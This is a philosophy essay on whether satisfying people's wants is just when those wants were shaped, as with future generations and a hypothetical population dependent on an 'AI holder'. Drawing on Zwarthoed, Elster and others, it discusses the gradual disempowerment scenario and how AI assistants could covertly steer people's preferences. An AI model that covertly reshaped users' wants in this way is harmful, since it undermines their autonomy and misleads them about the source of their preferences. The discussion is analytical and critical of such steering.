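# Shaping the Values of People Who Cannot Resist: Future Generations and Populations Dependent on AI Holders

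## Giving people what they want and changing what they want

Each generation helps shape what the next one wants, both by teaching children what to care about and because children get used to the world they find. This is a problem for philosophers who study intergenerational justice, or what living people owe to those who will live later, because a generation that can influence what its successors want can also influence how much it would take to satisfy them. Governments, churches and advertisers have tried to shape what living adults want, but those adults could usually ignore them, bargain or revolt. Some researchers now expect that advanced AI could leave whole populations dependent on whoever controls it, with very little to bargain with. Those populations would be in a somewhat similar position to future generations.

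*Justice Between Generations* (Meijers, 2018) describes a case called Cheap Justice. A generation uses natural resources faster than the planet can bear, destroys natural beauty and lowers the earth's productive capacity. It also raises its children to have preferences that take very few resources to satisfy. The children inherit much less than their parents had, yet they are just as well off, if being well off means getting what one wants. Meijers raises the case as a difficulty for welfarism, the view that justice means distributing well-being fairly, because a welfarist seems unable to call the parents' conduct unjust.

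The other case concerns people who are already alive. Suppose AI systems do nearly all the work in a country, and a single firm or government, the AI holder, controls those systems. The population lives on payments from the holder and gets its news and schooling through the holder's systems. The holder has promised to give people the lives they want. At first, many want a say in how the country is run, or demanding work, or land. The holder could provide these things at some sacrifice. It could instead spend twenty years steering what people hope for, until most want a comfortable flat and good entertainment and rarely think about what they wanted before, and then provide those.

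No country works this way. The case extends a scenario from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), in which people may keep an income through redistribution or a basic income while they lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. In much of that scenario, power drifts to AI systems themselves. This case puts an AI holder in charge instead, because only an identifiable party can have obligations to the people affected. Those people are a managed population, meaning that they depend on a more powerful party for their livelihood and information and cannot force it to change course.

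In both cases, a duty to satisfy people's wants requires only that what they have matches what they want, so changing either one can fulfill it. Zwarthoed (2015), in *Cheap Preferences and Intergenerational Justice*, describes two ways to do this. Under the "Resource Approach", a generation saves more for its successors or finds ways to make resources go further. Under the "Taste Approach", it influences its successors' preferences so that less will satisfy them.

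She has an example about bread that makes the trade easy to see. Imagine a people who could grow up equally satisfied on anything from five to ten pieces of bread a day, depending on how their elders raise them. Write *s*(*r*, *p*) for the satisfaction of a person with resources *r* and preferences *p*, and suppose the elders must bring *s* up to some level *H*. They can leave ten pieces a day for each person with the dearer tastes, or five for each person with the cheaper ones. Either way *s* reaches *H* and the elders have done what the duty demands, but with the cheaper tastes they have five pieces a head left over for themselves. (They cannot go below five. Zwarthoed ties the range to body size, and upbringing does not remove the need for calories.)

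Cheap preferences are preferences that need few resources to satisfy. Zwarthoed distinguishes them from poverty. Someone who lives on five pieces because she can afford no more, but still wants ten, has an expensive, unmet preference. So even to meet the literal wording of the duty, the elders in the example and the AI holder must make people really content, not just silent or resigned. What the AI holder saves may also differ from what the elders save. A wish for a share in government takes few material resources to satisfy, but granting it would reduce the holder's control.

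### Why neither group can push back

Future people are absent when the living make decisions, so they cannot vote, sue, strike or withhold anything the living need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* entry describes this asymmetry of power as permanent, unlike the balance of power among contemporaries, which shifts. The children in Cheap Justice are a partial exception, because they overlap with their parents. Teenagers argue and refuse, and adult children decide how to treat the old. But by the time they can do this, their parents have used up the resource and finished most of the upbringing.

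A managed population is present and can complain, but it has nothing the holder needs. Kulveit and colleagues trace the bargaining power of ordinary citizens to the state's dependence on them for labour, taxes and military service, which has given rulers a reason to educate people and extend political rights. They then consider what happens as AI takes over each function. If AI systems produce most of the output, the state can live on the revenue from them and has less reason to care whether its citizens are productive. If AI systems do the policing and soldiering, no officer is left to refuse an order, and surveillance may let the state stop a protest before it forms. If AI systems draft and apply the law, fewer officials have a say in how it is applied to people. Elections might continue throughout but matter less and less.

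Their nearest real example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or other outside income and so depends less on its taxpayers. *Position* (2026), a proposal for taxing AI use, repeats the argument and the comparison. The comparison supports only part of the conclusion. As Kulveit and colleagues observe, rentier states still hand out wealth to keep elites and the army loyal, so their rulers still need some people. No state has yet managed entirely without human cooperation, so the second case describes a limit that may or may not be reachable.

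The two kinds of helplessness also differ in how long they last. A managed population might recover some power, for instance if AI holders fell out with one another and competed for its support. People in the distant future cannot gain any power over those now living. But each new generation takes charge once its elders have died, while a managed population has no guarantee of ever doing so.

On Hume's account, a stronger party owes no justice to people who cannot resist it. In *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, he argued that rules of justice exist because they are useful, which they are only under certain conditions. Philosophers now call these the circumstances of justice, and Brandstedt (2015), in *The Circumstances of Intergenerational Justice*, lists them as moderate scarcity, limited concern for one another's interests, and rough equality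 of power. To isolate the role of equality, Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but so weak that they were "incapable of all resistance". Humans would owe them "gentle usage" out of humanity, but not justice, and the creatures would keep their possessions only by permission. Remote generations fit this description, and a fully managed population would come close. *Artificial Persons* (2026) traces rough equality to human limits such as bodily vulnerability and the inability to be in two places at once, and an AI holder acting through thousands of machines would escape some of these. Brian Barry objected, as Brandstedt reports, that Hume's doctrine implies the European conquest of America was not unjust, because justice did not apply to it. Hume himself wrote that Europeans' superiority over colonised peoples "tempted us to imagine" that Europeans stood to them as humans stand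 to animals, which suggests that the strong may be poor judges of whether the circumstances of justice hold. Brandstedt keeps the doctrine but treats justice as the answer to a practical problem that changes over time and can come to include future people. Even if Hume was right, the question about shaping wants remains, because the stronger party would still have a duty of gentle usage and could meet it either by treating the weak well or by getting them to expect less.

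### The wording of a duty and its point

Shaping someone means acting in a way that gives her certain wants or values, whether or not that is the aim. Her wants, or preferences, are what she would choose, and her values are the lasting standards by which she judges those wants. An AI holder could lead a woman to stop wanting political influence while she still believed that citizens ought to want it, and she might then feel that something was missing. If the holder also changed her values, she would consider her old wish foolish and tell anyone who asked that the change had done her good.

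People also change their own preferences, usually without noticing. In the fable, a hungry fox sees ripe grapes on a high trellis, cannot reach them, and declares them sour. Elster (2016), in *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983, based his account of adaptive preferences on this fable. People form or alter such preferences to fit the options they have. Elster was criticizing utilitarianism, which judges an arrangement by the welfare it produces. A utilitarian would see no loss of welfare if someone barred the fox from the grapes, since the fox thinks them sour anyway. But the fox thinks them sour only because he believed he could not have them, so his opinion of them is a strange reason for keeping them from him.

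In the two opening cases, another party decides what people can have and may also teach them that the rest isn't worth wanting, which nobody did to the fox. Elster's term covers both forming preferences and changing them, and the two cases illustrate one each. The children in Cheap Justice never wanted what their parents used up, whereas the managed population had wants and lost them. A preference that fits the term isn't necessarily bad, because giving up a hopeless wish can be sensible.

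Now suppose a landlord's lease obliges him to repair whatever his tenants complain about, and they complain of damp. He could fix the damp, or he could convince them that all old houses are like that. If he convinces them, the complaints stop and he has kept to the lease, but the tenants still breathe mould. This is formal satisfaction, which means meeting a duty as it is worded while failing the interest it exists to protect. The point of a duty is that interest, which belongs to the person the duty is owed to. In the lease, the point was the tenants' health and comfort, and their complaints were only a convenient sign that something was harming them.

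Talking about the point of a duty fits best with the interest theory of rights. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this theory, a right must protect some interest of its holder, who need not be able to demand or waive its enforcement. On the rival will theory, people have rights only if they can exercise them over someone else's conduct. Remote future people cannot, so on the will theory they have no rights against the living.

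The lease is an easy example because everyone agrees on its purpose. The purpose of a duty to satisfy people's wants is harder to settle. If the duty exists only so that people get what they want, the parents in Cheap Justice have fulfilled it. But if it protects something further, such as a person's control over her own life, they may have followed its wording and still failed their children.

### The world people inherit and what others teach them

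Zwarthoed distinguishes two ways in which a generation influences the preferences of the next. One is indirect, because children learn to like the world they are left. A child who grows up beside a dead river may not miss swimming in it, even if no adult ever told her that swimming was dull. The other is deliberate education, by which Zwarthoed means activities whose main purpose is to pass on knowledge, beliefs, habits and values. She includes education by parents and advertisers as well as by schools. Both count as shaping, and both occur in Cheap Justice.

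Intention does not cleanly separate giving people what they want from changing what they want. A government that knows how tastes adapt and still lets the river die foresees the children's indifference, even if it does not aim at it. Zwarthoed holds that people who understand how surroundings and upbringing form children's preferences can hardly treat those preferences as settled in advance, and that no education is perfectly neutral. Every generation therefore shapes the next, so an objection to Cheap Justice has to identify something more specific than the fact that it shapes people's preferences.

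An AI holder could also change what people want through both channels. This could happen without a plan, as work disappears, the places where people used to organise close, and people lower their hopes to fit what remains. The holder could also lower expectations deliberately, through a school curriculum and its instructions to the assistants that everyone talks to. Many cases fall between these two. Kulveit and colleagues point out that recommendation algorithms have already made online content more addictive, and they expect AI systems to find and exploit psychological weak spots more efficiently. A holder that trained its systems only to keep people using them could change what those people want as a by-product, without shaping the world they inherit or trying to teach them anything.

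### Four positions

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, has gone wrong in the two cases. Subjective welfarists hold that people are due well-being and that well-being is getting what one wants, so on their view shaping wants is allowed and may even be required. Zwarthoed works out this consequence for the upbringing of future generations. Others, including Elster, look at how the wants came about, and deny that satisfying a want settles what is just if the process behind it had already closed off the choice. A third position, which draws on the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, measures what people have left by some standard other than their wants, such as their capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to do or be something. *Future Generations and Concepts of Well-Being* extends this position to people not yet born. The last position, which the writer C. S. Lewis took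 in the 1940s, is that the wrong lies in the power the shapers hold. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) contains a version for AI, on which power over others needs legitimacy and proper authority even when its holders use it for good ends.

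## The view that shaping wants is allowed and may be required

*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes three families of theories of well-being. On mental-state theories, a person is well off if she has certain experiences, such as pleasure. Objective-list theories name goods, such as health or friendship, that make her life better whatever she thinks of them. On preference-satisfaction theories, which subjective welfarists accept, her own preferences set the standard. Much of the appeal of these theories is that a government or a parent who thinks poorly of her way of life can't overrule her if she knows the facts and is satisfied.

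The case for shaping wants starts from the same respect for each person's own standard. Suppose two people are equally satisfied with their lives, but one needs a large house and frequent flights to be satisfied, while the other needs a library card and some hills to walk in. A welfarist can't call the second person's life worse, and it leaves more resources for everyone else. Parents who could raise a child to want either life, and who expect flights to become scarce, have a reason to choose the second, partly for her own sake. Zwarthoed traces this idea to the Stoics and to Descartes's maxim that one should try to change one's desires rather than the order of the world. Many people would admire an adult who followed that advice, and the welfarist sees no reason to withhold the same benefit from a child who can't yet follow it herself.

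Parents also cannot stay out of the matter. *Parenting with Style* (Doepke and Zilibotti 2014) presents an economic model in which parents steer a child either by influencing what she wants or by restricting what she may choose, and the economy affects which method they use. Advertisers influence children's wants too, and Zwarthoed cites research from 1972 in which children under eight did not realise that advertisers wanted to sell them something. In a consumerist society, an unplanned upbringing tends to produce expensive tastes, so Zwarthoed thinks the real choice is between teaching cheap tastes and teaching expensive ones.

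Zwarthoed works out the consequences of subjective welfarism because any theory that gives weight to people's own view of how well off they are will face similar problems. She does not believe that subjective welfarism is the most plausible moral theory.

### Equal prospects for well-being

In the version Zwarthoed examines, each generation must leave the next with prospects for well-being at least as good as those it received. A person's prospects are the sum of scores for all the complete lives they could lead, with each life scored by how far it would satisfy them. In Zwarthoed's diagram, the sum is 40 for a member of either generation, although the later generation has lost one life plan and gained another. She prefers prospects to outcomes because nobody knows exactly what conditions future people will face, and because being able to choose one's life has value.

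Zwarthoed leaves out wants about other people's private lives, such as the Smiths' wish that the Joneses would convert to their religion. She also counts only rational preferences, meaning those a person would have after thinking calmly and carefully with the relevant information, allowing for what it takes to get that information. The later argument relies heavily on this second restriction.

To explain how we could compare the satisfaction of people born a century apart, Zwarthoed borrows an idea from the economist John Harsanyi, who thought that people can imagine fairly accurately what it is like for someone else to get what she wants. Parents and children could then agree on a common scale, the children could agree on one with their own children, and so on. The method is less convincing when parents shape their children's wants, because they would be agreeing on a scale with people whose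 judgement they had formed.

Where resources are scarce, the Taste Approach is one way to protect successors' prospects. According to Zwarthoed, Lippert-Rasmussen (2012) therefore concludes in *"Equality of What?" and Intergenerational Justice* that a generation is permitted to give its successors cheap preferences. Zwarthoed goes further and argues that if successors could not have equal prospects without cheap preferences, justice would require their elders to teach them such preferences. She thinks this condition may well hold, and cites a 2014 World Wildlife Fund estimate that humanity was using the regenerative capacity of one and a half Earths. It would need almost four if everyone lived like the average resident of Denmark or Belgium.

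The philosopher Richard Arneson pointed out that people with expensive tastes have more reason to work hard and invent things, so their tastes may increase the stock of resources. Zwarthoed replies that it would be imprudent to count on endless growth. That seems fair for natural resources, but it makes the requirement depend on scarcity, so a rich AI holder could not easily appeal to it. The managed population's wish for a say in government also already takes few resources to satisfy, so her argument gives the holder no reason to remove it.

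How cheap elders should make their children's tastes depends on what those tastes are compared with. Lippert-Rasmussen compares two generations and calls one's preferences more expensive if it would be less satisfied than the other with the same goods. Zwarthoed compares a generation's preferences with those it could have had under a different upbringing. In her bread example, the people who need between five and ten pieces a day have shorter neighbours, who could grow up satisfied with anything from one piece to seven. The neighbours' tastes are cheap by the first comparison if they need no more than five pieces, but by the second only if they need just one. Elders who follow the second comparison have to lower their children's wants to the least that could satisfy a rational person.

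### Which wants count after a change

A defender of shaping also has to say whether to judge it by what people wanted before or by what they want afterwards. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) begins with someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer to be single, and that if she stays single she will prefer to be married. Bykvist then shows that two attractive principles conflict in some cases where wants change. The first is that a life is good for a person if she would favour it while leading it. The second is that if she would prefer life A to life B whichever of them she led, then A is better for her.

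Suppose that when she leads A, she feels indifferent to it (0) and dislikes the idea of B (−2). When she leads B, she likes it (6) but likes the idea of A even more (8). She prefers A whichever life she leads, so by the second principle A is better for her. Yet by the first principle B is good for her and A isn't.

Bykvist gives up the second principle. He counts only how a person feels about a life while she is leading it, not how she would have felt about it had she never led it. He doubts that full information would make her wants agree across the two lives, because some wants express ideals, and people want their ideals met even if they later give them up. Someone who wants to be honest wants this even for a future in which she has become dishonest and no longer cares.

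Bykvist's test gives the welfarist an answer to the complaint that people would never have wanted the lives they end up with. Suppose a woman in the managed population could lead any of three lives, and would rate each one while living it. The numbers here are invented. If she keeps her wish for political influence and never gets any, she rates her life at −5. If she keeps the wish and gets the influence, she rates it at 5. If the AI holder talks her out of the wish and gives her a comfortable flat, she also rates it at 5. By Bykvist's test, the last two lives are equally good for her, even if seeing the third in advance would horrify her, so the holder may choose whichever of the two it prefers.

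This argument has limits. To keep his model simple, Bykvist assumes that a person has the same attitudes throughout a given life, and he sets aside conflicts between her earlier and later attitudes. That fits the children in Cheap Justice, who never had other wants, better than it fits an adult who wanted one thing for forty years before someone taught her to want another. Saying that two possible versions of her like their lives equally also requires comparing strengths of feeling across lives, which he admits is controversial.

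Bykvist also says that only things a person positively favours are good for her, not things she merely prefers to their absence. Otherwise, a provider could give people a wish not to have headaches, make sure they had none, and claim to have improved their lives, even though most people feel neutral about not having a headache. Resignation is therefore not enough on his view either.

### Contentment with worthless things

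Zwarthoed considers three objections to cheap preferences. One, the Objective Good Objection, is that people might learn to be satisfied with things that have no value, as in Brian Barry's picture of descendants who are content with plastic trees. She answers that cheap things can have value, as watching sunsets does. She adds that her theory counts only rational preferences, and a person who understood the effects of a bad diet would not come to prefer it unless they had some other aim, as a hunger striker does.

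The answer works for bad food, because the person herself cares about the harm it does, but it works less well for the trees. Someone who grew up among plastic trees could know all about forests and still not miss real ones. Zwarthoed admits that adults reconsider their preferences using habits and tastes from childhood, so careful thought may not undo the effects of their upbringing.

Bykvist went further in the later *Preference Formation and Intergenerational Justice* (2009), which Gosseries and Meyer summarise in *Intergenerational Justice and Its Challenges*, their introduction to the same volume. He thought that fitting desires to the world troubles people less because it is easy than because the resulting desires are for things that do not seem worth caring about. He therefore required that what a person favours must also merit concern. A theory with this requirement is no longer purely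 subjective by Zwarthoed's definition. The requirement also may not help the managed population much, because a comfortable home and good entertainment do merit some concern.

### Unfairness and the freedom to revise

The Fairness Objection, which Zwarthoed takes from Lippert-Rasmussen, concerns elders who spend what they save on their own expensive tastes. She compares them to the Thénardiers in *Les Misérables*, who live comfortably while raising Cosette in hardship.

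Zwarthoed first replies that frugality is hard to teach without practising it. She quotes the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who made a point of wearing a watch his children would not be seen with and clothes his sons had outgrown. Elders who set such an example would acquire more frugal tastes and no longer want the resources they had freed. But she grants that nobody knows exactly how far children copy role models, and that adults without children or pupils could go on spending. An AI holder that taught through its software would have even less need to set an example.

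She puts more weight on a second reply, which she reaches through the Autonomy Objection. The objection is that teaching children particular preferences undermines their ability to decide for themselves how to live. She describes two extreme methods of teaching. Conditioning bypasses the child's judgement to produce the desired preferences, as in *Brave New World*, where people "never want what they can't get". Liberal Education may also pass on cheap preferences, but it teaches children to reflect critically on what they have learned.

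Whether Liberal Education respects autonomy depends on when a person must be autonomous. Matthew Clayton, a philosopher of education, distinguishes autonomy as a precondition from autonomy as an end-state. If autonomy is a precondition, educators must not give a child any values until she can judge them, and Clayton holds that they should follow this rule for religion. If it is an end-state, they may give her values so long as she grows up able to reject them. Zwarthoed argues that for consumption habits only autonomy as an end-state is attainable, since a child has to eat and wear something long before she can form a view about it.

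This argument is about children. Adults in the managed population can already judge what the holder offers them, so the holder can ask them first. Zwarthoed's permission to shape wants now and seek approval later does not extend to adults without further argument.

A welfarist also needs a reason to prefer Liberal Education, since Conditioning more reliably keeps people's wants satisfiable with few resources. Zwarthoed offers two reasons, both based on well-being. The first is Joseph Raz's argument that autonomy suits modern conditions, in which people have to cope with new technology, kinds of work and moral views. The second is that a person's upbringing may have given her preferences that do not fit her personality, and being able to revise them lets her find a life she can endorse. Ronald Dworkin thought that nothing adds to the value of a life unless the person living it endorses it.

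She then raises the difficulty, for her second reason, that a clever enough educator could instil the endorsement along with the preference. Dworkin would say such endorsement isn't genuine, but a welfarist needs to know why that matters if the person feels just as satisfied.

Zwarthoed gives two answers. The first is that people differ in ways that educators cannot change. A society might teach everyone to like a vegan diet, and some people might later lose the ability to use plant protein efficiently. If their teachers had also conditioned them to feel impure when they eat meat, they would keep to a diet that harms them. The second answer is that parents, churches and companies will try to give children many other preferences, such as those about sex or religion, and some of these will be bad for them. Children need to be able to question these preferences, and a person who has learned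 to question her religious upbringing can also question her frugality.

### What the next generation must inherit

The ability to revise one's wants is of little use to someone who could never satisfy the new ones. Zwarthoed concludes that elders who teach cheap preferences must leave more resources than those preferences require, so that their successors have a real chance of moving to more expensive ones. This is her main answer to the Fairness Objection, because it means elders may not use up everything their children have learned to do without.

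She does not think they must save as much as they can. Many of their successors will stay frugal, and people revise their preferences all the time without being rich. She uses a test from Raz, by which the successors need varied options. A choice between a flat in the city and a cottage in the country gives a person more to decide than a choice among a hundred similar houses. She leaves the cost of an adequate range of options to further research.

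In an example with made-up numbers, a person needs 10 units of resources to be satisfied. Shaping her wants takes 2 units and lowers her need to 4, so the provider meets its duty with 6. If 30% of people later revise their wants and need 10 again, the provider must find another 6 units for each of them.

| What the provider does | Cost per person, in units |
|---|---|
| Satisfies the original wants | 10 |
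| Shapes wants, and nobody revises | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Shapes wants, and 30% revise | 4 + 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.8 on average |
| Shapes wants, with a full reserve for everyone | 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 set aside |

The last two rows describe the same population under different precautions. If people change their minds independently, a provider responsible for millions can predict the total closely and hold little more than 7.8 units per person. But tastes often change together, for instance when a movement spreads or people discover that someone has been steering them. To be ready for everyone to change their minds at once, a provider must set aside 12 units per person, which is more than the 10 it would have needed if it had left their wants alone. If only 30% changed their minds, it could recover most of the reserve later, but it could not use it in the meantime.

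At 7.8 units, the provider still saves 2.2 units per person, and shaping still uses fewer resources on average unless more than two-thirds of people revise. This agrees with Zwarthoed's own conclusion that elders may save less than they otherwise would, but not as little as Conditioning would allow. The Fairness Objection is weaker but still applies.

### Weakening people's ability to revise

The provider can also reduce the number of people who revise. Cutting the share from 30% to 5% would lower the average cost to 6.3 units, and cutting it to zero would return the average to 6. So a provider that cares only about cost will prevent revision altogether if it can do so for less than 1.8 units per person. It might drop critical reflection from the curriculum, or keep people from hearing about lives that would cost more.

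A welfarist can object in some cases. Suppose that a third of those who would have revised their wants, or 10% of the population, would have done so because their modest wants never suited them. If they can't revise, they stay dissatisfied on 4 units, so the provider has failed in its duty to them. The other 20% were satisfied and would have revised only because they came across something else they liked. They lose no satisfaction if they never come across it. A provider that could tell the two groups apart could let the first revise and stop the second from doing so, which would meet its duty for 6 + 0.1 × 6 = 6.6 units.

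Zwarthoed's requirement that preferences be rational may not rule this out. Under that requirement, satisfying the second group's cheap wants does not count as well-being if calm and informed thought would have led them to wants that cost more to satisfy. But if the shaping went deep enough, they might think it over with all the facts and keep the same wants. She herself says that rationality is not enough to justify autonomy-friendly methods, because a person can reason well about how to get what she wants without ever asking whether she wants the right things. Measuring prospects rather than outcomes also gives only limited protection. Lives that a person has no taste for add little to her total, and the provider can make up the difference with other lives that are cheap to provide.

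That leaves Zwarthoed's reasons for thinking that autonomy makes people better off, which depend on circumstances. They are fairly strong for ordinary parents, who can't predict the world their children will live in, can't keep churches and advertisers away from them, and can't teach critical thinking only to those who will need it. They would be weaker for an AI holder that ran the schools and the news, kept conditions stable and dealt with each person separately through their own AI assistant. Such a holder could still misjudge what suits people, and it would be less likely to find out if they could not change their minds. A welfarist can therefore argue that it should leave them able to do so, as a safeguard against its mistakes. But this argument would weaken as the holder got better at predicting what would satisfy people. According to Zwarthoed, most defenders of cheap preferences,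 including Lippert-Rasmussen, want education to leave autonomy intact. To demand this of a holder that makes no mistakes, they would have to value autonomy for something other than the satisfaction it brings.

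## The view that the wrong lies in how the wants were formed

Elster values autonomy for something other than satisfaction, so he asks how people came to have their wants. Richard Holton, a philosopher who wrote the preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, points out that a utilitarian has no guidance when people adapt easily. If people's wants adapted without limit to whatever they had, every policy would satisfy them. An AI holder ruling such a population could do anything and still keep its promise to give people the lives they want.

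### Adaptation and other ways in which wants change

On Elster's account, adaptation is a causal process that works "behind the back" of the person it affects. The fox is uncomfortable because he wants grapes he can't have. A drive he is unaware of removes the discomfort by changing what he wants, without his deciding to change it.

People also change their wants by learning. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, discusses Elster's example of a farmer who has worked in the city and goes back to the countryside. The farmer may have learned from trying both lives that the country suits him better, or he may just have been used to it. Learning and habit both tend to produce lasting changes, whereas the fox would presumably want the grapes again if someone lowered the vine. An observer can't easily tell whether the farmer's preference comes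 from learning or habit.

Precommitment leaves a person's wants alone and changes her options. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to follow the sirens. Precommitment can also occur together with a change in wants. A soldier who asks to go to the front gives up the option of staying safe, and may then become braver because he has no choice. He may even have asked to go because he hoped to become braver.

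That hope would make it a case of character planning, in which someone sees her options and deliberately changes her wants to suit them. Elster's models are the Stoics and the Buddhists, and he does not object to what they do. But he came to think he had been too optimistic about character planning, and he warns in the preface to *Sour Grapes* that there are limits to what people can achieve by it. For instance, someone who tries hard to be spontaneous will fail because she is trying.

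Elster can use the distinction to answer welfarists who cite Descartes's maxim about changing one's desires rather than the world. An adult who follows the maxim is planning her own character, but she isn't doing that if an AI holder changes her desires for her, even if she ends up with the same desires.

Elster also expected adaptation and character planning to have different effects. Adaptation tends to go too far, so that the fox thinks worse of the grapes than he needs to. A person who plans her character can fit her wants more exactly to her options, and tends to do so by placing more value on what she has. Mongin finds this promising but points out that nobody has tested it. Testing it would be difficult because people often mix the two processes, as the soldier may do.

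### Freedom to do otherwise

Elster tests whether a want is adaptive by asking whether the person was free to do otherwise. A lack of alternatives might explain why a woman wants to stay at home if that is her only option, but not if she knows she could take a job. Elster uses the same idea to answer a puzzle about freedom. If people are free to the extent that nobody stops them from doing what they want, a ruler could make them freer by removing the wants he intended to frustrate. He could not do this if freedom also required that they be able to do otherwise.

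This test can show that someone's wants are not an adaptation to limited options, but it can't rule out manipulation. Suppose the AI holder spends twenty years convincing people that politics is tedious, and then restores elections. A woman who doesn't bother to vote now could, so a lack of options doesn't explain her indifference, but the twenty years of persuasion still do.

Mongin describes two more formal tests in Elster's work. Someone's wants are presumed autonomous under the first test if she thinks something out of reach would be better than anything she can have. The second, which Elster proposed tentatively, is that a change in her options should not make her reverse a clear preference between two things.

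These tests conflict in one of Elster's main examples, which compares life before the Industrial Revolution, the industrial society that followed, and a fairer industrial society that people could imagine but not have. After the revolution, people ranked the fairer society highest, so their wants passed the first test. But they had reversed their ranking of the old life and the new one, so their wants failed the second. Mongin also finds it puzzling that Elster credits people with opinions about an industrial society before there was one. The same difficulty would arise if someone asked the children in Cheap Justice how much they would value a landscape they had never seen.

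The first test is still useful for the managed population. If many people kept wanting a say in government that they could not have, that would be evidence that their wants had not simply adapted to what they could get. Contentment would not prove that their wants had adapted, because some people may never have cared about politics.

Elster also asks whether the people who benefit from resignation produced it. Rulers gain from having subjects who expect little, but he distrusts the inference that they made their subjects that way. As Mongin explains Elster's view, the fact that a social institution benefits someone explains why it exists only if there is a mechanism through which the benefit keeps it going. Subjects may lower their hopes by themselves, to make their lives bearable, and their rulers may benefit without having caused it.

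An AI holder could be lucky in the same way. If work disappeared and people gradually stopped wanting it, the holder would save money without trying to change anyone's mind. Elster's complaint about the wants would still apply, since they would be just as adaptive. But the holder would be less to blame than one that had planned the change, unless it had closed off the work because it foresaw that people would get used to losing it.

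### Influence that has to stay hidden

Elster never fully defines autonomy. He treats it as whatever remains once we set aside the desires that suspect mechanisms have shaped. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, objects that this is circular, because we need to know what autonomy is before we can say why those mechanisms are suspect.

Colburn also thinks that Elster fails to separate adaptation from character planning. Elster calls adaptation causal, but character planning has causes too. He also calls adaptation unconscious, but so is becoming hungry, and hunger doesn't usually threaten anyone's autonomy. Elster's third suggestion is that drives produce adaptation, while character planning follows from a person's preferences about her own preferences. Colburn responds with the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's case of a wife brought up to value obedience, who doesn't want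 to wash the dishes and wishes she didn't have such disobedient wants. By Elster's third suggestion, she would be planning her character if she suppressed her reluctance, although the reluctance seems more her own than the wish to be obedient. Colburn contrasts her with someone who is always hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can afford more of it. This is character planning even though her hunger drives it.

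Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. To decide for herself, a person must meet two conditions. The first is that she would judge the things she pursues to be valuable if she thought about it, even if she never has. A talented pianist who becomes a cancer researcher may never have weighed the two careers, but she could explain her choice if asked. The second is independence, which means that nothing interferes with her reflection in a way that makes the decision less her own.

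Covert influence destroys independence. A want is covertly influenced, in Colburn's sense, if its explanation has to stay hidden from the person who has it, because it would stop being the right explanation if she knew about it. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. People in the audience want ice cream at the interval and think they want it because it is delicious. If someone told them about the advertisements, they might still want it, but the explanation would have to change. They would either find their own reason for eating ice cream or reject the desire and experience it as an unwelcome craving.

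The fox is in a similar position to the audience. He can't go on believing that the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because he can't reach them. So Colburn concludes that adaptation is always covert and character planning never is, even when a person uses covert methods on herself. Someone who has failed to change her wants openly could ask an expert to change them without her noticing. She would still know why they had changed, because she had asked for it.

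### Shaping that people know about

Suppose the AI holder announces that it doesn't want to share power, and that for the next twenty years its schools, films and AI assistants will encourage people to care about their homes instead of politics.

Some of this influence might stop working once people knew about it. Crisp describes a brand of cosmetics whose advertisements appeal to an unconscious desire for adventure. If the advertisements said outright that adventurous people should buy this brand, customers would laugh. Some of the holder's films might depend on concealment in the same way, but other methods would not. A woman could agree that the films had made her care more about her home and still think a home is worth caring about. In her case the influence isn't covert, so Colburn's condition gives no reason to object.

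Even after the announcement, she might know that her assistant was steering her but not which of her wants it had produced. She would still give her own reasons for each of those wants and be wrong about where it came from. To avoid covert influence, the holder would have to let people trace particular wants to their causes, and publishing the general plan would not do that.

Something would still seem wrong with the programme even if people could trace every want, because the holder would be repeating one message to people who could not escape it and refusing them a say. Colburn can accept this, since he claims that independence requires the absence of covert influence but leaves open whether it requires anything else. He mentions a related worry from the philosopher David Zimmerman about people who have very few options and consciously set out to get rid of the desires that make them unhappy.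 They hide nothing from themselves, but what they do is much more troubling than ordinary character planning. If it is troubling because they have so few options, an account of how they formed their wants can't fully explain what is wrong.

### In defence of adaptation

Several philosophers think that Elster judges adaptation too harshly. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, argues that critics of adaptation have confused several different psychological changes. He distinguishes five, and the table illustrates them using the example of a woman who once wanted a say in government.

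| Change | What she might say afterwards |
|---|---|
| Moral condemnation | I would like a say, but it is wrong of me to want one. |
| Resignation | I would like a say, but what I want makes no difference. |
| Hellenistic adaptation | Wanting a say only made me unhappy, and I no longer want one. |
| Sour grapes | Having a say is not worth wanting for anyone. |
| Habitual disparagement | Whenever I think about politics, I feel disgust. |

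Breakey fully approves of only the third change. After the first two, she still has the want but has stopped acting on it. In the fourth, she adopts a belief about the world for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. In the fifth, she covers up a desire that would return if someone offered her a vote. He thinks many complaints about adaptive preferences, including Martha Nussbaum's, are really about resignation or moral beliefs that others have instilled.

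The name "Hellenistic" refers to the Stoics and Epicureans, who taught that it is unwise to want what one is unlikely to get. Among the reasons Breakey collects from them is that such wants lead to anxiety and then disappointment. Wanting can also be unpleasant in itself, like an itch, and a hopeless want takes time and effort away from wants a person could satisfy. Breakey doesn't think this advice leads to an unambitious life, because the Stoics worked hard at difficult things and found satisfaction in doing them well, whether or not they succeeded.

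Breakey allows Hellenistic adaptation to be largely unconscious, so long as the person is aware at some level that she isn't getting what she wants. This is a problem for Colburn's claim that adaptation is always covert. Someone who has got over a former lover may realise only later that she stopped wanting him because he was never coming back. The explanation is still true once she realises it, and she need not want him again. Colburn's argument works for the fox because the fox has acquired a belief about the grapes that he could not keep if he knew its cause, but people can stop wanting something without acquiring such a belief.

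Breakey also relies on a test from the philosopher Donald Bruckner's 2009 defence of adaptive preferences. Elster asks whether a person acquired her preference autonomously, whereas Bruckner asks whether she could autonomously keep it. On his view, an adaptive preference is rational if she would endorse it after examining it. Since most people want to be happy, they would usually endorse having given up a want that only made them miserable.

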